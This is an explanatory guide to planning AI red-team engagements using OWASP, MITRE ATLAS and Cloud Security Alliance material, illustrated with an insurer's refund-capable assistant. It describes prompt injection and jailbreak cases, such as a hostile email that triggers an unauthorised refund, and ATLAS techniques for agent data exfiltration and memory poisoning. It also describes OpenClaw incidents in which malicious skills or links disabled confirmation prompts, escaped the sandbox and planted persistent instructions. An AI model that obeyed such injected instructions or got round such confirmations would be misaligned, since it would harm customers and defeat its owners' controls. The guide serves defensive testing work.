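# Community security guides for AI red-team engagements: OWASP, MITRE ATLAS and the Cloud Security Alliance

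## The three organisations and what they publish

AI red teaming means attacking an AI system, with its owner's permission, to find failures before others do. Three nonprofit bodies publish free guidance on it: the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a community of software security volunteers; MITRE, an American research company that runs research centres for the US government; and the Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an association formed around cloud computing. Together they have published lists of risks, a catalogue of attacks, several sets of testing instructions and a checklist for buyers, under similar-sounding titles.

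### Red teaming and penetration testing

Red teaming came to AI from computer security. In an interview about its early work on attacks against machine learning, MITRE described the red-teamer as an "ethical hacker" who exposes weaknesses so the owner can strengthen the system. MITRE also advised testers to start from real threats, since nobody can test for every weakness they might imagine.

A penetration test is a narrower exercise, in which testers are authorised to try to break into a computer system within an agreed scope and time. They usually target a fault in code or configuration, such as a login page that accepts database commands, and an attack on such a fault tends to work every time. With a language model, the same message may fail nine times and succeed on the tenth, which is why OWASP's *AI security testing* asks for the rate at which an attack worked rather than a single pass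 or fail. AI red teams also look for failures that involve no break-in, such as an abusive reply or a false statement about what an insurance policy covers.

Red teaming and conventional application testing don't replace each other. The server behind an AI tool can have the same vulnerabilities as any other web server, and OWASP recommends that teams testing AI agents combine both kinds of testing. An engagement is one red-team exercise, from agreeing on the scope to retesting the fixes.

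### The vocabulary, on one example

Suppose an insurer runs a customer-service assistant that uses the company's policy documents to answer questions, reads incoming email, and can issue refunds of up to $200 through a tool. The assistant is built on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a great deal of text to produce more of it. The model and everything the insurer has put around it (the chat window, documents, mailbox and refund tool) make up a language model application. A test finding about the model alone may not apply to the whole application. According to OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, a company that rents its model from a supplier is still responsible for the security of its own prompts, documents and tool permissions.

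In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents for each question and the model answers from them. When a customer asks about flood damage, the insurer's assistant looks up the relevant policy pages and writes its answer from them. The model therefore takes in text from the policy pages as well as from the customer, so anyone who can alter a page can alter the answer.

An agent is an AI system that plans steps and acts through tools such as email, databases or code. The insurer's assistant is a limited agent because it has a refund tool. In a 2025 edition of its AI Exchange, OWASP compared agents to voice assistants that can send email and invite other assistants into the conversation. It said an owner would probably want to be asked before an assistant sent a thousand emails.

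Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the chat, and indirect when it arrives in a document, email or web page. For the insurer, an indirect injection would be an email whose wording leads the assistant to pay a refund no rule allows, perhaps while it is working for a different customer.

A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to produce what its developers trained or told it to refuse. A customer who gets the model to give advice on faking a burglary claim has jailbroken it, even if no money changes hands. Jailbreaking and prompt injection overlap in practice. For example, OWASP's procedure for testing prompt injection includes jailbreak attempts among the attack inputs.

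A guardrail is a filter, instruction or permission check that developers place around a model to block unwanted inputs, outputs or actions. Their strength varies widely. The insurer could write "never refund more than $200" into the model's standing instructions, or make the payment system reject any larger sum. OWASP warns that prompt injection can defeat a control that exists only in the instructions. The payment system would enforce its limit regardless of the model's input.

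### Who pays, and who writes

OWASP is an online community supported by a small foundation, a US charity established in 2004. Volunteers run its more than 250 projects, and members elect a board of seven. OWASP's *Impact Report 2025* shows income of $4.59 million for the year, including $2.0 million from conference sponsorship and $347,000 from 84 corporate supporters. Companies therefore supplied at least half of the money. In its donations policy, OWASP describes the foundation as "strictly vendor neutral" and says it endorses none of its supporters.

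OWASP's GenAI Security Project, which publishes most of its red-teaming material, also has its own sponsors. The project announced the first ones in November 2024, when OWASP argued that their money would help keep the project's resources open and neutral. In September 2026 it added four companies that sell security products: F5 and WitnessAI as gold sponsors, and Evoke Security and Mondoo as silver sponsors (OWASP, 2026).

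MITRE (2026) reports revenue of $2.1 billion for fiscal 2021, several hundred times OWASP's. It operates six of the 42 federally funded research and development centres in the United States, which government agencies pay for and outside organisations run. The sponsors listed in MITRE's factsheet on these centres (2025) include the Federal Aviation Administration, the Treasury, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). By law, such centres cannot manufacture products or compete directly with industry (MITRE, *R&D Centers*), so MITRE has less to gain than a security vendor when a company buys a test.

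The Cloud Security Alliance, which published the *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide* in 2025, is a nonprofit that companies pay to join. It also offers training and professional certificates and has a separate charity for AI work, the CSAI Foundation.

Most contributors are volunteers with jobs elsewhere, many of them at firms that sell security. OWASP (2025) reported that more than 600 experts from over 130 companies had contributed to its GenAI Security Project by March 2025. Under OWASP's *Project Governance*, anyone may join, and people gain a say in decisions by contributing. Contributors take part as individuals, and OWASP promises in *Becoming a Project Contributor* to name significant contributors in each document, so readers can check who employs them. Some firms that contribute are also sponsors. The chief executive of NeuralTrust, which sells security for AI agents, told OWASP (2026)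 that the firm was proud to be both, and NeuralTrust (2026) later announced that it had also contributed to OWASP's red-teaming manual.

The CSA draws on similar people. Huang (2024), in *Book Introduction*, signed as co-chair of two CSA AI safety working groups and as chief executive of DistributedApps.ai. Even MITRE's catalogue has corporate co-authors, including Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. This is sensible, because people who attack AI systems for a living know the most about how the attacks work. But "nonprofit" then describes the publisher and not necessarily the authors, which matters most when a company is choosing whom to hire.

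None of these documents is binding in itself. The insurer could ignore them all without breaking any rule, unless it had signed a contract that named one of the guides. OWASP offers its GenAI material under an open licence, with no warranty of accuracy.

### The documents in order of date

MITRE ATLAS, the oldest of the guides, began as an attempt to get security staff to take attacks on machine learning systems seriously. Microsoft's *Cyberattacks against machine learning systems are more common than you think* (2020) reported a survey in which security analysts generally regarded such attacks as a concern for the future. Microsoft and MITRE, with eleven other organisations, responded with a table of known attack methods called the Adversarial ML Threat Matrix. A second version followed in spring 2021 and, according to MITRE, was renamed ATLAS (Adversarial Threat Landscape for Artificial-Intelligence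 Systems).

- 2020 to 2021: MITRE ATLAS catalogues the aims and methods of people who attack AI systems. MITRE takes the entries from observed attacks and red-team demonstrations, and modelled the format on ATT&CK, its catalogue of ordinary cyberattacks.
- May 2023: OWASP started the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranking of the most serious risks in products that use language models. For the current edition, of August 2026, OWASP (2026) drew on thousands of real incidents as well as expert opinion.
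- 23 January 2025: OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025) introduces the whole activity, for managers and legal teams as well as testers.
- 28 May 2025: the CSA's *Agentic AI Red Teaming Guide*, a joint work with OWASP's AI Exchange, gives test steps for agents, where older methods fall short.
- Late 2025: the OWASP AI Testing Guide sets out repeatable tests for AI systems.
- December 2025: the Top 10 for Agentic Applications from OWASP (2025) does for agents what the earlier list does for language model products.
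- February 2026: OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling* helps a company judge the firms and software on offer. It appears with the project's other testing documents in OWASP's *AI Red Teaming & Evaluation*.
- 20 October 2026: OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026) takes testers through an engagement in eight phases, from planning to remediation. A draft had been open for public comment since July.

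These fall into four kinds, and the insurer would use each at a different moment.

| Kind of document | What it contains | Which ones | Use to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of risks | A short ranking of dangers, with remedies | The two OWASP Top 10 lists | Persuading managers that the refund tool needs attention |
| Catalogue of attacks | Attackers' aims and methods, entry by entry | MITRE ATLAS | Working out what a hostile email could attempt |
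| Test procedure | Steps for planning, running and recording tests | OWASP's Guide, Testing Guide and Manual; the CSA guide | Running the engagement |
| Buyer's checklist | Criteria for judging a seller of tests or tools | OWASP's vendor criteria | Choosing between two bids |

The most common confusion is probably between the first and third rows. A Top 10 list is meant to raise awareness and is deliberately incomplete, as the *AI Security Overview* points out. A tester who only works through the ten entries has not followed a test procedure. The January 2025 guide is harder to classify. OWASP presented it as a set of checklists and frameworks for each organisation to adapt, and it mixes an introduction for newcomers with advice on technique.

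### Why OWASP has two AI projects

The AI Exchange, which co-wrote the CSA guide, is a separate OWASP project from the one behind the Manual and the Top 10 lists, mostly for historical reasons. Rob van der Veer, a Dutch AI engineer and security specialist, founded the Exchange in October 2022 as a guide to the security and privacy of AI in general. The other project began seven months later when, according to OWASP, a small group of security professionals and researchers saw that companies were adopting language models with hardly any guidance on securing them. It started with a Top 10 list, then added checklists, guides and working groups until its original name no longer fitted.

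In February 2025, Springett, then vice chair of OWASP's board, asked the committee that oversees projects to review both AI projects for flagship status, OWASP's highest rank (Springett, 2025, *Flagship status for two AI projects*). The committee answered that the decision belonged to the board alone because it involved strategic and political factors that the committee could not judge. Both projects received the status in March. At the same time, the Top 10 project became the GenAI Security Project, and the original list became one of its several initiatives.

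Their scopes overlap, but the Exchange covers every kind of AI. If the insurer also had an older statistical model that flagged suspicious claims, the Exchange would apply to it and the GenAI material would not. The Exchange is a single copyright-free text under continuous revision, while the GenAI project issues separate documents with dates and version numbers. An insurer and its testers can therefore write "Manual, version 1.0" into an agreement and know what they have agreed to, but to cite the Exchange safely they would need to keep a copy from the day they signed.

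The Exchange also contributes to formal standards. Its founding aim, according to OWASP's *AI Exchange Charter*, was to drive other bodies' standards rather than set its own, and an official liaison lets its authors give text directly to the groups that draft them. The main result so far is ISO/IEC 27090, an international standard on security threats to AI systems, which ISO/IEC (2026) published on 14 October 2026. OWASP says it contributed 70 pages and that the Exchange was in effect the main source.

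It is harder to tell how much of that text survived. Drafting began in 2022. According to IsecT's commentary, *ISO/IEC 27090* (2026), the finished standard gives about a page to each of a dozen or more threats, so the drafters must have condensed heavily if they used most of what the Exchange sent. IsecT also finds that the standard concentrates on deliberate attacks and largely passes over accidents and insiders. The standard is guidance that organisations can choose whether to follow.

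A second standard, prEN 18282, could carry more weight because it is the draft security standard for the European Union's AI Act. The Exchange has contributed another 70 pages to it. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, the law presumes that a company which follows it meets the matching requirements of the Act, so companies could end up complying by following text that volunteers first wrote. Van der Veer, who founded the project, is also co-editor of the standard, a post to which EU member states elected him. In February 2025 he told the OWASP board that the text had gone to the European Commission and member states for consultation (van der Veer, 2025, *OWASP's role in standardization*). The project's volunteers, including people from banks, consultancies and OpenAI, reviewed the standard again in the summer of 2026, according to OWASP's contributor list. It was still a draft in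 November 2026.

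## Deciding what to test and setting the limits

A request to "test our AI" leaves open which system testers should attack, what they should try to achieve and when they must stop. OWASP's January 2025 guide has eight strategy steps for settling these questions and four phases that help set the scope. It also lists topics for the rules of engagement, which state in writing what testers may touch and when, and whom they must alert.

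The insurer's assistant needs a fuller description before anyone can scope a test. Suppose the insurer rents the language model from a supplier and reaches it over the internet. Customers log in to a chat window on the insurer's website. The assistant also reads every message sent to the customer-service address, including messages from strangers. It answers from a retrieval store, a searchable copy of the policy documents. A program rebuilds the store each night from a shared folder, which forty employees and an outside contractor can edit. The refund tool takes a policy number and an amount. The payment system caps each refund at $200, but the model decides whether the customer is owed one.

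### Eight steps from request to report

OWASP based its strategy on PASTA, the Process for Attack Simulation and Threat Analysis. PASTA is a method of threat modelling, which means working out from a system's design how someone could attack it and what harm would follow. According to *PASTA Threat Modeling Methodology* (2025), a University of Wisconsin chapter on the method, it dates from 2015 and begins with the objectives of the business as well as those of security and compliance. OWASP's eight steps have the same emphasis:

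1. Risk-based scoping: choose applications by their importance and by what they have the power to do. The insurer's assistant handles personal data and pays out money, so it ranks high.
2. Cross-functional collaboration: get legal, risk and security staff to agree on measures, on acceptable thresholds and on who hears about a serious finding.
3. Tailored assessment: decide how much the testers should know and what access they should have at the start.
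4. Clear objectives: name the outcomes that testers will try to cause, such as a refund that no rule allows.
5. Threat modelling and vulnerability assessment: ask what could go wrong, what would undermine trust in the system and how the company would respond.
6. Reconnaissance and decomposition: find out how the model and the application around it work.
7. Attack modelling and exploitation: design realistic attacks for every objective and carry them out.
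8. Risk analysis and reporting: assess the findings, recommend fixes and set out who needs to act.

*Understanding the 7 Stages of PASTA Threat Modeling*, published by VerSprite, the firm of the method's co-creator, lists the stages of PASTA itself as objectives, technical scope, application decomposition, threat analysis, vulnerability analysis, attack modelling, and risk and impact analysis. OWASP merged the threat and vulnerability stages and added the steps on collaboration and on tailoring the assessment. It also moved decomposition after threat modelling. PASTA's order seems better here, because the insurer can't list the threats to its mailbox until someone has noticed that the assistant reads email from strangers.

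Some of OWASP's advice on reconnaissance suits only companies with their own models. It recommends investigating the model's internal structure, down to the number of layers, which a customer renting a model usually can't see. The red-teaming guide from Japan's national AI safety institute (Japan AISI) has more practical advice for the insurer. It recommends that testers get system and network diagrams, then trace what feeds text into the model and what the model's output can trigger.

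### Harm without an attacker

OWASP counts the model itself and its outputs among the adversaries, even though the model need not intend any harm. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a developer asks for help securing an application, and the model unintentionally produces code with a hidden weakness. Testers therefore have to play ordinary customers with honest questions as well as attackers.

OWASP refers readers to three NIST documents for the outer limits of scope: the AI Risk Management Framework, its companion profile for generative AI, and a set of secure software development practices. It uses the generative AI profile to identify three things to establish before a test, which are the system's stage in its life cycle, whether the risk lies in the model, the infrastructure or the wider ecosystem, and the source of the risk. In the insurer's case, the assistant is already in operation, the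 largest risk lies in its connection to the refund tool, and a likely source is an email from a stranger. OWASP also suggests asking the system's owners what they most fear losing. Its example is theft of a custom model, but the insurer doesn't have one.

### Four phases as a boundary

OWASP's blueprint divides testing into model, implementation, system and runtime phases. A company that rents its model can do most of this testing, but only limited testing in the model phase.

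| Phase | What it covers | What it should deliver | With a rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Bias, toxic output, built-in defences, the model's origin and its training data | Reports on vulnerabilities, robustness, defences, risk, and ethics and bias | Testers can send the model questions but can't inspect its training |
| Implementation | Guardrails, standing instructions, retrieval documents and filters | A list of controls that failed, with the type of input that defeated each | Open to testing wherever the company built or configured the part |
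| System | Servers, databases, tool connections and outside software components | A map of what an attacker can reach through the assistant | The company's own servers and connections, but not the supplier's |
| Runtime | Staff, customers, business processes and interactions between AI components | An account of the harm to customers and to daily work | Open to testing in full |

OWASP specifies deliverables only for the model phase. The entries for the other phases are suggestions based on what those phases cover. A company with a rented model will do most of its testing in the other phases, so it will have to write its own list of deliverables.

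OWASP's testing categories also overlap. Its overview puts the poisoning of retrieval documents under implementation, but its introduction to system testing mentions retrieval too. The insurer and another firm could therefore both buy "implementation testing" and receive different work. An agreement is safer if it names the components to be tested, such as the retrieval store, the mailbox and the refund tool.

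The phases don't have to run in order or all at once. OWASP ties them to the life of the system, with checks on a model's origin when the company acquires it and attacks on the running application once it is in service. If a jailbreak works on the bare model, testers can then try it on the full assistant to see whether the insurer's guardrails stop it. Other tests don't need the model. OWASP notes that testers may be able to check a filter for abusive language more quickly by writing the abuse themselves than by getting the model to produce it.

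### Four choices to settle first

The insurer must first choose an application. OWASP would start with those that face customers, handle sensitive data or trigger business actions, and leave simple text classifiers for later. The assistant meets all three criteria. OWASP is right to say only that internal applications *might* be less risky, because an internal assistant that searches every claims file could expose far more than a public one that sees only policy wording. OWASP also recommends an inventory of where the organisation uses language models, so that the ranking includes tools that staff have adopted without approval.

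The next decision is how much access the testers get. In black-box testing, they start with no inside knowledge, as most outside attackers would. In white-box testing, they receive the full design. In gray-box testing, they receive part of it, perhaps the assistant's standing instructions and a list of its tools. An assumed-breach test starts as if an attacker's first step had already succeeded, for example with testers already able to edit a policy page.

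Black-box testing is the most realistic, but a hired team has only days to probe the assistant, while a criminal can spend months. OWASP thinks gray-box or assumed-breach testing may be more valuable when a model is deeply integrated into business processes, as the insurer's is. But attacks found this way may depend on knowledge an outsider would struggle to get, so testers should record what each attack required. Japan AISI notes that one engagement can mix access levels. A commercial model basically allows only black-box tests, but the insurer can give testers access to the inside of every part it built itself.

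The insurer must also decide whether to attack a test copy or the live system. OWASP wants test environments that closely resemble the real deployment. Attacks on a live system can slow it down, trigger its defences or, if it learns from its users, damage it in ways that are hard to reverse. Japan AISI suggests using a staging or development copy where live testing is too difficult, but cautions that the results may differ. Testing a copy with last month's filters or an empty retrieval store would reveal little about the real assistant. The insurer could run the attacks on a faithful copy, then make a few harmless checks on the live system to confirm that both have the same settings.

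Finally, the insurer could limit the test to security or include bias, toxicity and false answers. OWASP favours the wider scope, and so does Japan AISI, which treats toxic output, misinformation and fairness as essential alongside security and privacy. But these additional subjects need different experts and leave less time for testing the refund tool. HiddenLayer, which sells security for AI systems, warns that a vague or overly broad scope can dilute an engagement.

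An insurer's test should cover false answers. Promptfoo, which makes red-teaming software, cites the case of Air Canada, which was liable for false advice its chatbot had given a customer. OWASP describes a test of a carmaker's Japanese chatbot. When testers asked in English about legal blood alcohol limits, the answers followed the law of English-speaking countries. A security-only test would probably have missed this, because it involved no attack. The same method would show whether the insurer's assistant explains a policy differently to customers who write in another language or dialect.

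### Rules of engagement

In its chapter on mature red teaming, OWASP says each engagement needs clear objectives, explicit success criteria, and a precise list of what is in scope and off limits. It sorts the rules of engagement into operational guidelines, such as approved tools and emergency procedures; safety controls, such as data handling and the ability to roll back changes; and ethical boundaries, such as privacy and restricted content. OWASP gives no sample wording under these headings, so the insurer has to write the rules itself.

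Authorisation comes first. Microsoft no longer requires advance approval for penetration tests on Azure, its cloud service, but outside testers need explicit written authorisation from the owner of the resources. Microsoft recommends putting this authorisation in the service agreement and keeping it at hand in case automated monitoring flags the test. The insurer can authorise attacks only on what it owns, not on its email provider or its bank. Japan AISI also recommends that contracts with hired testers cover confidential information, required security measures, a ban on subcontracting, and liability for anything that goes wrong.

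The model supplier's terms are easy to overlook, and they can forbid what the testers have come to do. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) observed that usage policies generally prohibit inputs that elicit a range of undesirable outputs, and testers often need such inputs. The current terms of three large suppliers differ:

- Under Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, customers need prior authorisation to bypass guardrails in its products through jailbreaking or prompt injection. The policy does allow authorised security testing of a customer's own systems, but that permission sits in a separate section on breaking into computers and networks. It may not cover a jailbreak of Claude, Anthropic's model.
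- OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) prohibit "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", with exceptions case by case. In OpenAI's *Safety best practices*, however, the company recommends that developers red-team their own applications, including for prompt injection. A jailbreak attempt on the insurer's assistant could fall under both.
- Microsoft encourages customers to try to break out of AI system boundaries, including restrictions in the standing instructions, within their own part of its cloud. It bans denial-of-service tests, access to other people's data and any exploitation beyond an initial proof, and it may interrupt even a valid test.

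Anthropic's policy also covers customers who reach Claude through a cloud provider, so more than one set of terms can apply. The insurer should send the supplier the scope of the test and ask for written confirmation. It should also give testers a separate account, because if they shared the live assistant's account and the supplier suspended it, customer service would go down too.

Approval can take weeks if testers want to use a restricted model as an attack tool. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* gives approved security teams access with fewer blocks on offensive work. Anthropic aims to review red-team applications in two weeks but says high demand is slowing reviews. An outside testing firm has to apply in its own name and needs a further approval, which takes about a week, before it can work for clients.

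OWASP advises against using real user data without consent and anonymisation. The insurer can fill its test copy with invented customers, which also limits what reaches other companies. For example, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, keeps all traffic to Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 on its Bedrock service for up to 30 days to detect abuse, according to its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*. The rules should state where the testers store their transcripts and when they delete them.

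Deconfliction means making sure defenders can tell the test from a real attack. OWASP includes it in scoping but doesn't explain how to do it. Japan AISI suggests that testers consult the people responsible for monitoring and, if necessary, have them suppress alerts, because tests can flood the logs. But if alerts are suppressed, testers can't find out whether the defenders would have noticed them, which OWASP says a red team may also want to test. The insurer could instead tell only one senior defender the test's dates, accounts and network addresses. That person could also spot a real attack during the test, which Japan AISI tells teams to prepare for.

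Escalation rules set who is told about a problem and how soon. Japan AISI recommends agreeing in advance on criteria for stopping or continuing, and on reporting urgent flaws immediately rather than in the final report. OWASP suggests that a clear escalation procedure may be the most important sign of a mature red-teaming organisation. If testers find on the second day that any stranger can trigger a refund, the insurer should be able to switch off the live refund tool that afternoon.

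Tools that can do lasting damage need to be isolated, because an agent under attack may take unexpected actions. The test copy's refund tool can write to a dummy ledger that moves no money, and the copy's outgoing email can be restricted to test addresses. The dummy ledger must enforce the same $200 limit and return the same error messages as the real payment system. Otherwise testers may report failures that couldn't happen in service or miss real ones.

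### A one-page scope for the insurer

The insurer and its testers might agree on the following page.

| Item | Agreed terms |
|---|---|
| System | A test copy of the assistant with the live model version, instructions, filters and permissions, and a copy of the retrieval store |
| Assets | Customers' personal data, refund money, the accuracy of policy answers, the policy folder and the mailbox |
| Attackers | A stranger who can only send email; a logged-in customer; a contractor who can edit the policy folder |
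| Access | Gray-box: testers receive the instructions, refund rules and system diagram. Assumed breach for the contractor: testers start with editing rights |
| Objectives | Obtain a refund that the rules don't allow, or several that together exceed $200; see another customer's data; alter an answer through an email or policy page; obtain a false statement about cover or an unreviewed refusal of a claim; find answers that vary with the customer's language or dialect |
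| Exclusions | The supplier's servers, the live payment system, real customer data, the email provider, deception of employees, and floods of traffic |
| Safeguards | Dummy refund ledger, test-only email addresses, separate supplier account, daily limit on model requests, nightly restoration of the test copy |
| Stop conditions | Real customer data appears; money or email leaves the test copy; the live service slows; the supplier blocks the account; someone outside the test seems to be attacking |
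| Contacts | The security manager, by phone, for any stop or critical finding. Testing resumes only with the manager's written agreement |
| Days | 15 for testing: 2 to map the system and check the copy, 2 on chat, 3 on email, 3 on the retrieval store, 2 on the refund tool, 2 on false answers and bias, 1 in reserve. Then 3 for the report and 2 for retesting |

The days are illustrative, but their split depends on who the attackers are. Email gets more time than chat because a stranger can send an email without an account. One objective covers several refunds because the payment system checks each payment separately, so ten refunds of $150 would pass. Another covers a claim refused without human review, because of the supplier's terms as well as concern for customers. Anthropic requires a qualified person to review AI recommendations on the outcome of a claim, although the insurer may pay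 a claim without that review where the law permits. OpenAI also prohibits automating high-stakes insurance actions without human review.

The page gives no target for the number of flaws. OWASP mentions such counts as a way to measure success, but adds that the most important thing is whether the engagement tested the planned use cases and attacks. A target could also lead testers to collect ten minor flaws in the chat window and leave the mailbox untested. Testers can choose methods for each objective from a catalogue such as MITRE ATLAS.

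### Two easy omissions

Testing only the chat window can miss attacks that reach the model by other routes. Testers may focus on it because anyone can open it and it looks like the product, and because the common tools, as OWASP notes, typically specialise in standalone models and web interfaces. In the insurer's case, testers might spend two weeks typing demands for refunds, see the assistant refuse them all, and report that the refund tool is safe. They would not have tested an email from a stranger, which reaches the same model and the same tool without anyone logging in.

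The retrieval store is easy to leave out of a test because it looks like ordinary file storage rather than part of the AI. A Microsoft threat model for a chatbot on Azure lists the retrieval service among the components that indirect prompt injection affects. A test limited to the chat window would probably not reveal what the insurer's contractor could do by altering a policy page.

A store can also leak without anyone altering it. OWASP describes attacks on Microsoft's Copilot assistant, shown at the Black Hat security conference in 2024, that mostly exploited weak search permissions rather than flaws in the model. Where permissions are poorly organized, an attacker can ask for sensitive documents in plain language. If someone at the insurer had saved a spreadsheet of claims in the policy folder, the nightly rebuild would copy it into the store, and a customer might get details from it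 by asking an ordinary question. Testers would find this only if their copy of the store included everything that was in the folder, with invented names in place of real ones.

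## Choosing attacks with MITRE ATLAS

The insurer's one-page scope lists outcomes for testers to attempt, such as a refund that the rules don't allow, but not the attacks that might produce them. Testers can find candidate attacks in MITRE ATLAS, which contains more than a hundred techniques. Many won't apply to any given product, so most of the work is choosing which ones to try.

### How MITRE organises the catalogue

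ATLAS has the same structure as the older ATT&CK catalogue. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, such as getting into a system or getting data out of it. A technique is a way of reaching that aim, and a sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique. A case study lists the techniques used in one incident or demonstration. A mitigation is a defence that may help against certain techniques. Each kind of entry has its own identifier format.

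| Kind of entry | Example | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| Tactic | Initial Access | AML.TA0004 |
| Technique | LLM Prompt Injection | AML.T0051 |
| Sub-technique | LLM Prompt Injection: Indirect | AML.T0051.001 |
| Case study | Remote control of an agent through prompt injection | AML.CS0051 |
| Mitigation | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | AML.M0004 |

The prefixes matter because the numbers repeat. AML.T0051 and AML.CS0051 are different kinds of entry, and ATT&CK's TA0001 is Initial Access while AML.TA0001 is AI Attack Staging.

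The July 2026 release of MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026) has 16 tactics, 14 of which reference the matching tactic in ATT&CK. The other two are AI Model Access (gaining some way to use or inspect the model) and AI Attack Staging (preparing an attack for that particular model). CyberDefenders' *What Is MITRE ATLAS?*, a training company's guide, describes a 2020 exercise that used both. Microsoft's red team tried to get an internal model to approve cloud resources that it should have refused. The team queried the model until it could build a working copy, searched for inputs that the copy mishandled, and then used them on the original.

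Many ATLAS techniques have a counterpart in ATT&CK. In a drive-by compromise, for example, someone visits a web page and the page attacks their computer. In the ATLAS version, the visitor can be an AI agent and the page can contain a prompt injection.

MITRE has also added prompt injection and data theft through AI agents to ATT&CK itself, in version 20, released on 13 October 2026, according to the Japanese news report *MITRE ATT&CK v20公開、AI悪用・MFA回避の攻撃手法を追加* (三村, 2026). A finding about the insurer's mailbox might therefore have an identifier in both ATLAS and ATT&CK. ATT&CK is far larger than ATLAS. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) gives 227 techniques for company networks alone. Testers who need ordinary attacks on the insurer's servers should still use ATT&CK.

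### Grades of evidence

In autumn 2025 MITRE began to grade each technique by the evidence for its use. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) defines three grades of what it calls maturity:

- Feasible: the technique has worked in a research or academic setting.
- Demonstrated: it has worked in a red-team exercise, or in a demonstration on a realistic AI system.
- Realized: a malicious attacker has used it in a real incident.

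The matrix on the ATLAS website has a filter for these grades, which can help when testers have more candidate techniques than they have time to try. For example, MITRE grades Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation (AML.T0086) as realized. In it, an attacker gets an agent to send data out with one of its own tools, such as email. The insurer's assistant can send email and look up customers, so testers have good reason to try this technique early.

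Testers would do better to rank attacks by the harm they could cause and the access they require, then use the grade to decide between close cases. A grade reflects evidence from anywhere in the world, not the weaknesses of one system. For example, AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning (AML.T0099), tampering with a data source that an agent consults, was graded only "feasible" in the July release, but forty employees and a contractor can edit the insurer's policy folder.

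A technique and its sub-technique can also have different grades. PromptRiskDB, a public copy of the ATLAS data, lists prompt injection as realized but its indirect form as demonstrated. A tester planning a hostile email needs the grade for the indirect form. The two grades differ because of what has been documented, so it would be unwise to tell the insurer's managers that nobody has yet attacked a company this way.

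### Growth, and the arrival of agents

The number of techniques in ATLAS has more than tripled since its launch. The launch figures come from MITRE (2021), and those for version 5.0.0 come from MITRE's 2025 update page. The November 2025 figures are from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, which took them from MITRE's changelog. CyberDefenders counted the entries for May 2026.

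| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2021 (2.0.0) | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| Autumn 2025 (5.0.0) | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| November 2025 (5.1.0) | 16 | 84 | 56 | 42 |
| May 2026 (2026.05) | 16 | 101 | about 70 | 57 |

In June and July 2026, MITRE added entries on stolen login cookies, malware that receives commands through an AI assistant's web page, and poisoned AI components that attackers publish for others to download. MITRE now releases updates monthly, so a test plan should state which release it used.

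Some of the growth in these figures comes from applying old methods to new targets, so they don't show that attacks tripled. Process Discovery (finding out what runs on a computer) and OS Credential Dumping (stealing its passwords) were both added in October 2025, but they are established methods.

Version 5.0.0 introduced many of the catalogue's terms for attacks on agents. MITRE developed these techniques with Zenity, which sells security for AI agents. The changelog lists 15 new techniques and sub-techniques, including planting instructions in an agent's memory, changing its configuration, finding out which tools it has, and using it to collect data or passwords. MITRE also renamed LLM Plugin Compromise to AI Agent Tool Invocation, so an older test report may use a name that is no longer in the matrix.

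Zenity describes five more techniques in the first update of 2026. The AI Service API technique came from the SesameOp case, in which malware received its commands through an OpenAI service so that the traffic looked legitimate. The other four are stealing passwords through an agent's tools, poisoning the data those tools read, using the tools to destroy data, and luring a web-browsing agent into clicking or copying something harmful.

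Zenity has a commercial interest in convincing companies that they need protection made for agents, but anyone can check the grades and case studies. In the July release, MITRE graded two of the five techniques as realized, two as demonstrated and one as only feasible, so the evidence for them varies a good deal.

Other companies contribute through Secure AI, a project of MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense. Cunningham and Dotter (2026) report in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* that the latest phase contributed more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 mitigations and 20 case studies. They thank 16 organisations, including five banks. Banks have much the same worries about customer data and payments as the insurer.

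### The OpenClaw investigation

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that can act across a user's systems without continuous human oversight. Users extend it with skills, which are add-ons that developers share through an online registry. In February 2026 MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four security incidents involving OpenClaw and mapped each to ATLAS:

- 25 January (AML.CS0048): a security researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels exposed on the public internet. The researcher could read the login credentials of connected applications in a configuration file. By typing into the agent's chat, the researcher also gained full control of the container, the isolated environment in which the agent ran.
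- 26 January (AML.CS0049): researchers published a skill with a malicious prompt hidden inside it. Once the agent executed the skill, it could run any code on the user's computer. The researchers also exploited flaws in the registry to make the skill look trustworthy, and it reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour.
- 1 February (AML.CS0050): a researcher showed that a single click on a crafted link could compromise the user's whole computer in milliseconds. The attack changed the agent's settings, which could switch off the requests for user confirmation and let commands run outside the isolated environment.
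- 3 February (AML.CS0051): HiddenLayer hid instructions in a web page that led the agent to run a script. The script planted further instructions in the agent's future system prompts, so an attacker could keep sending it commands from a remote server.

MITRE broke each incident into techniques, drew them as a graph of attack paths, and looked for the techniques that recurred. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) calls these techniques chokepoints because attackers rely on them. The most common were direct and indirect prompt injection, tool invocation, and changes to the agent's configuration. A defence against one of these techniques could block several attacks, and a tester with little time could start with them.

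The report is less helpful on how to defend one of them. MITRE listed possible mitigations for prompt injection, including limits on which tools an agent may use after reading untrusted data. For changes to the configuration, it said only that mitigations were still under investigation.

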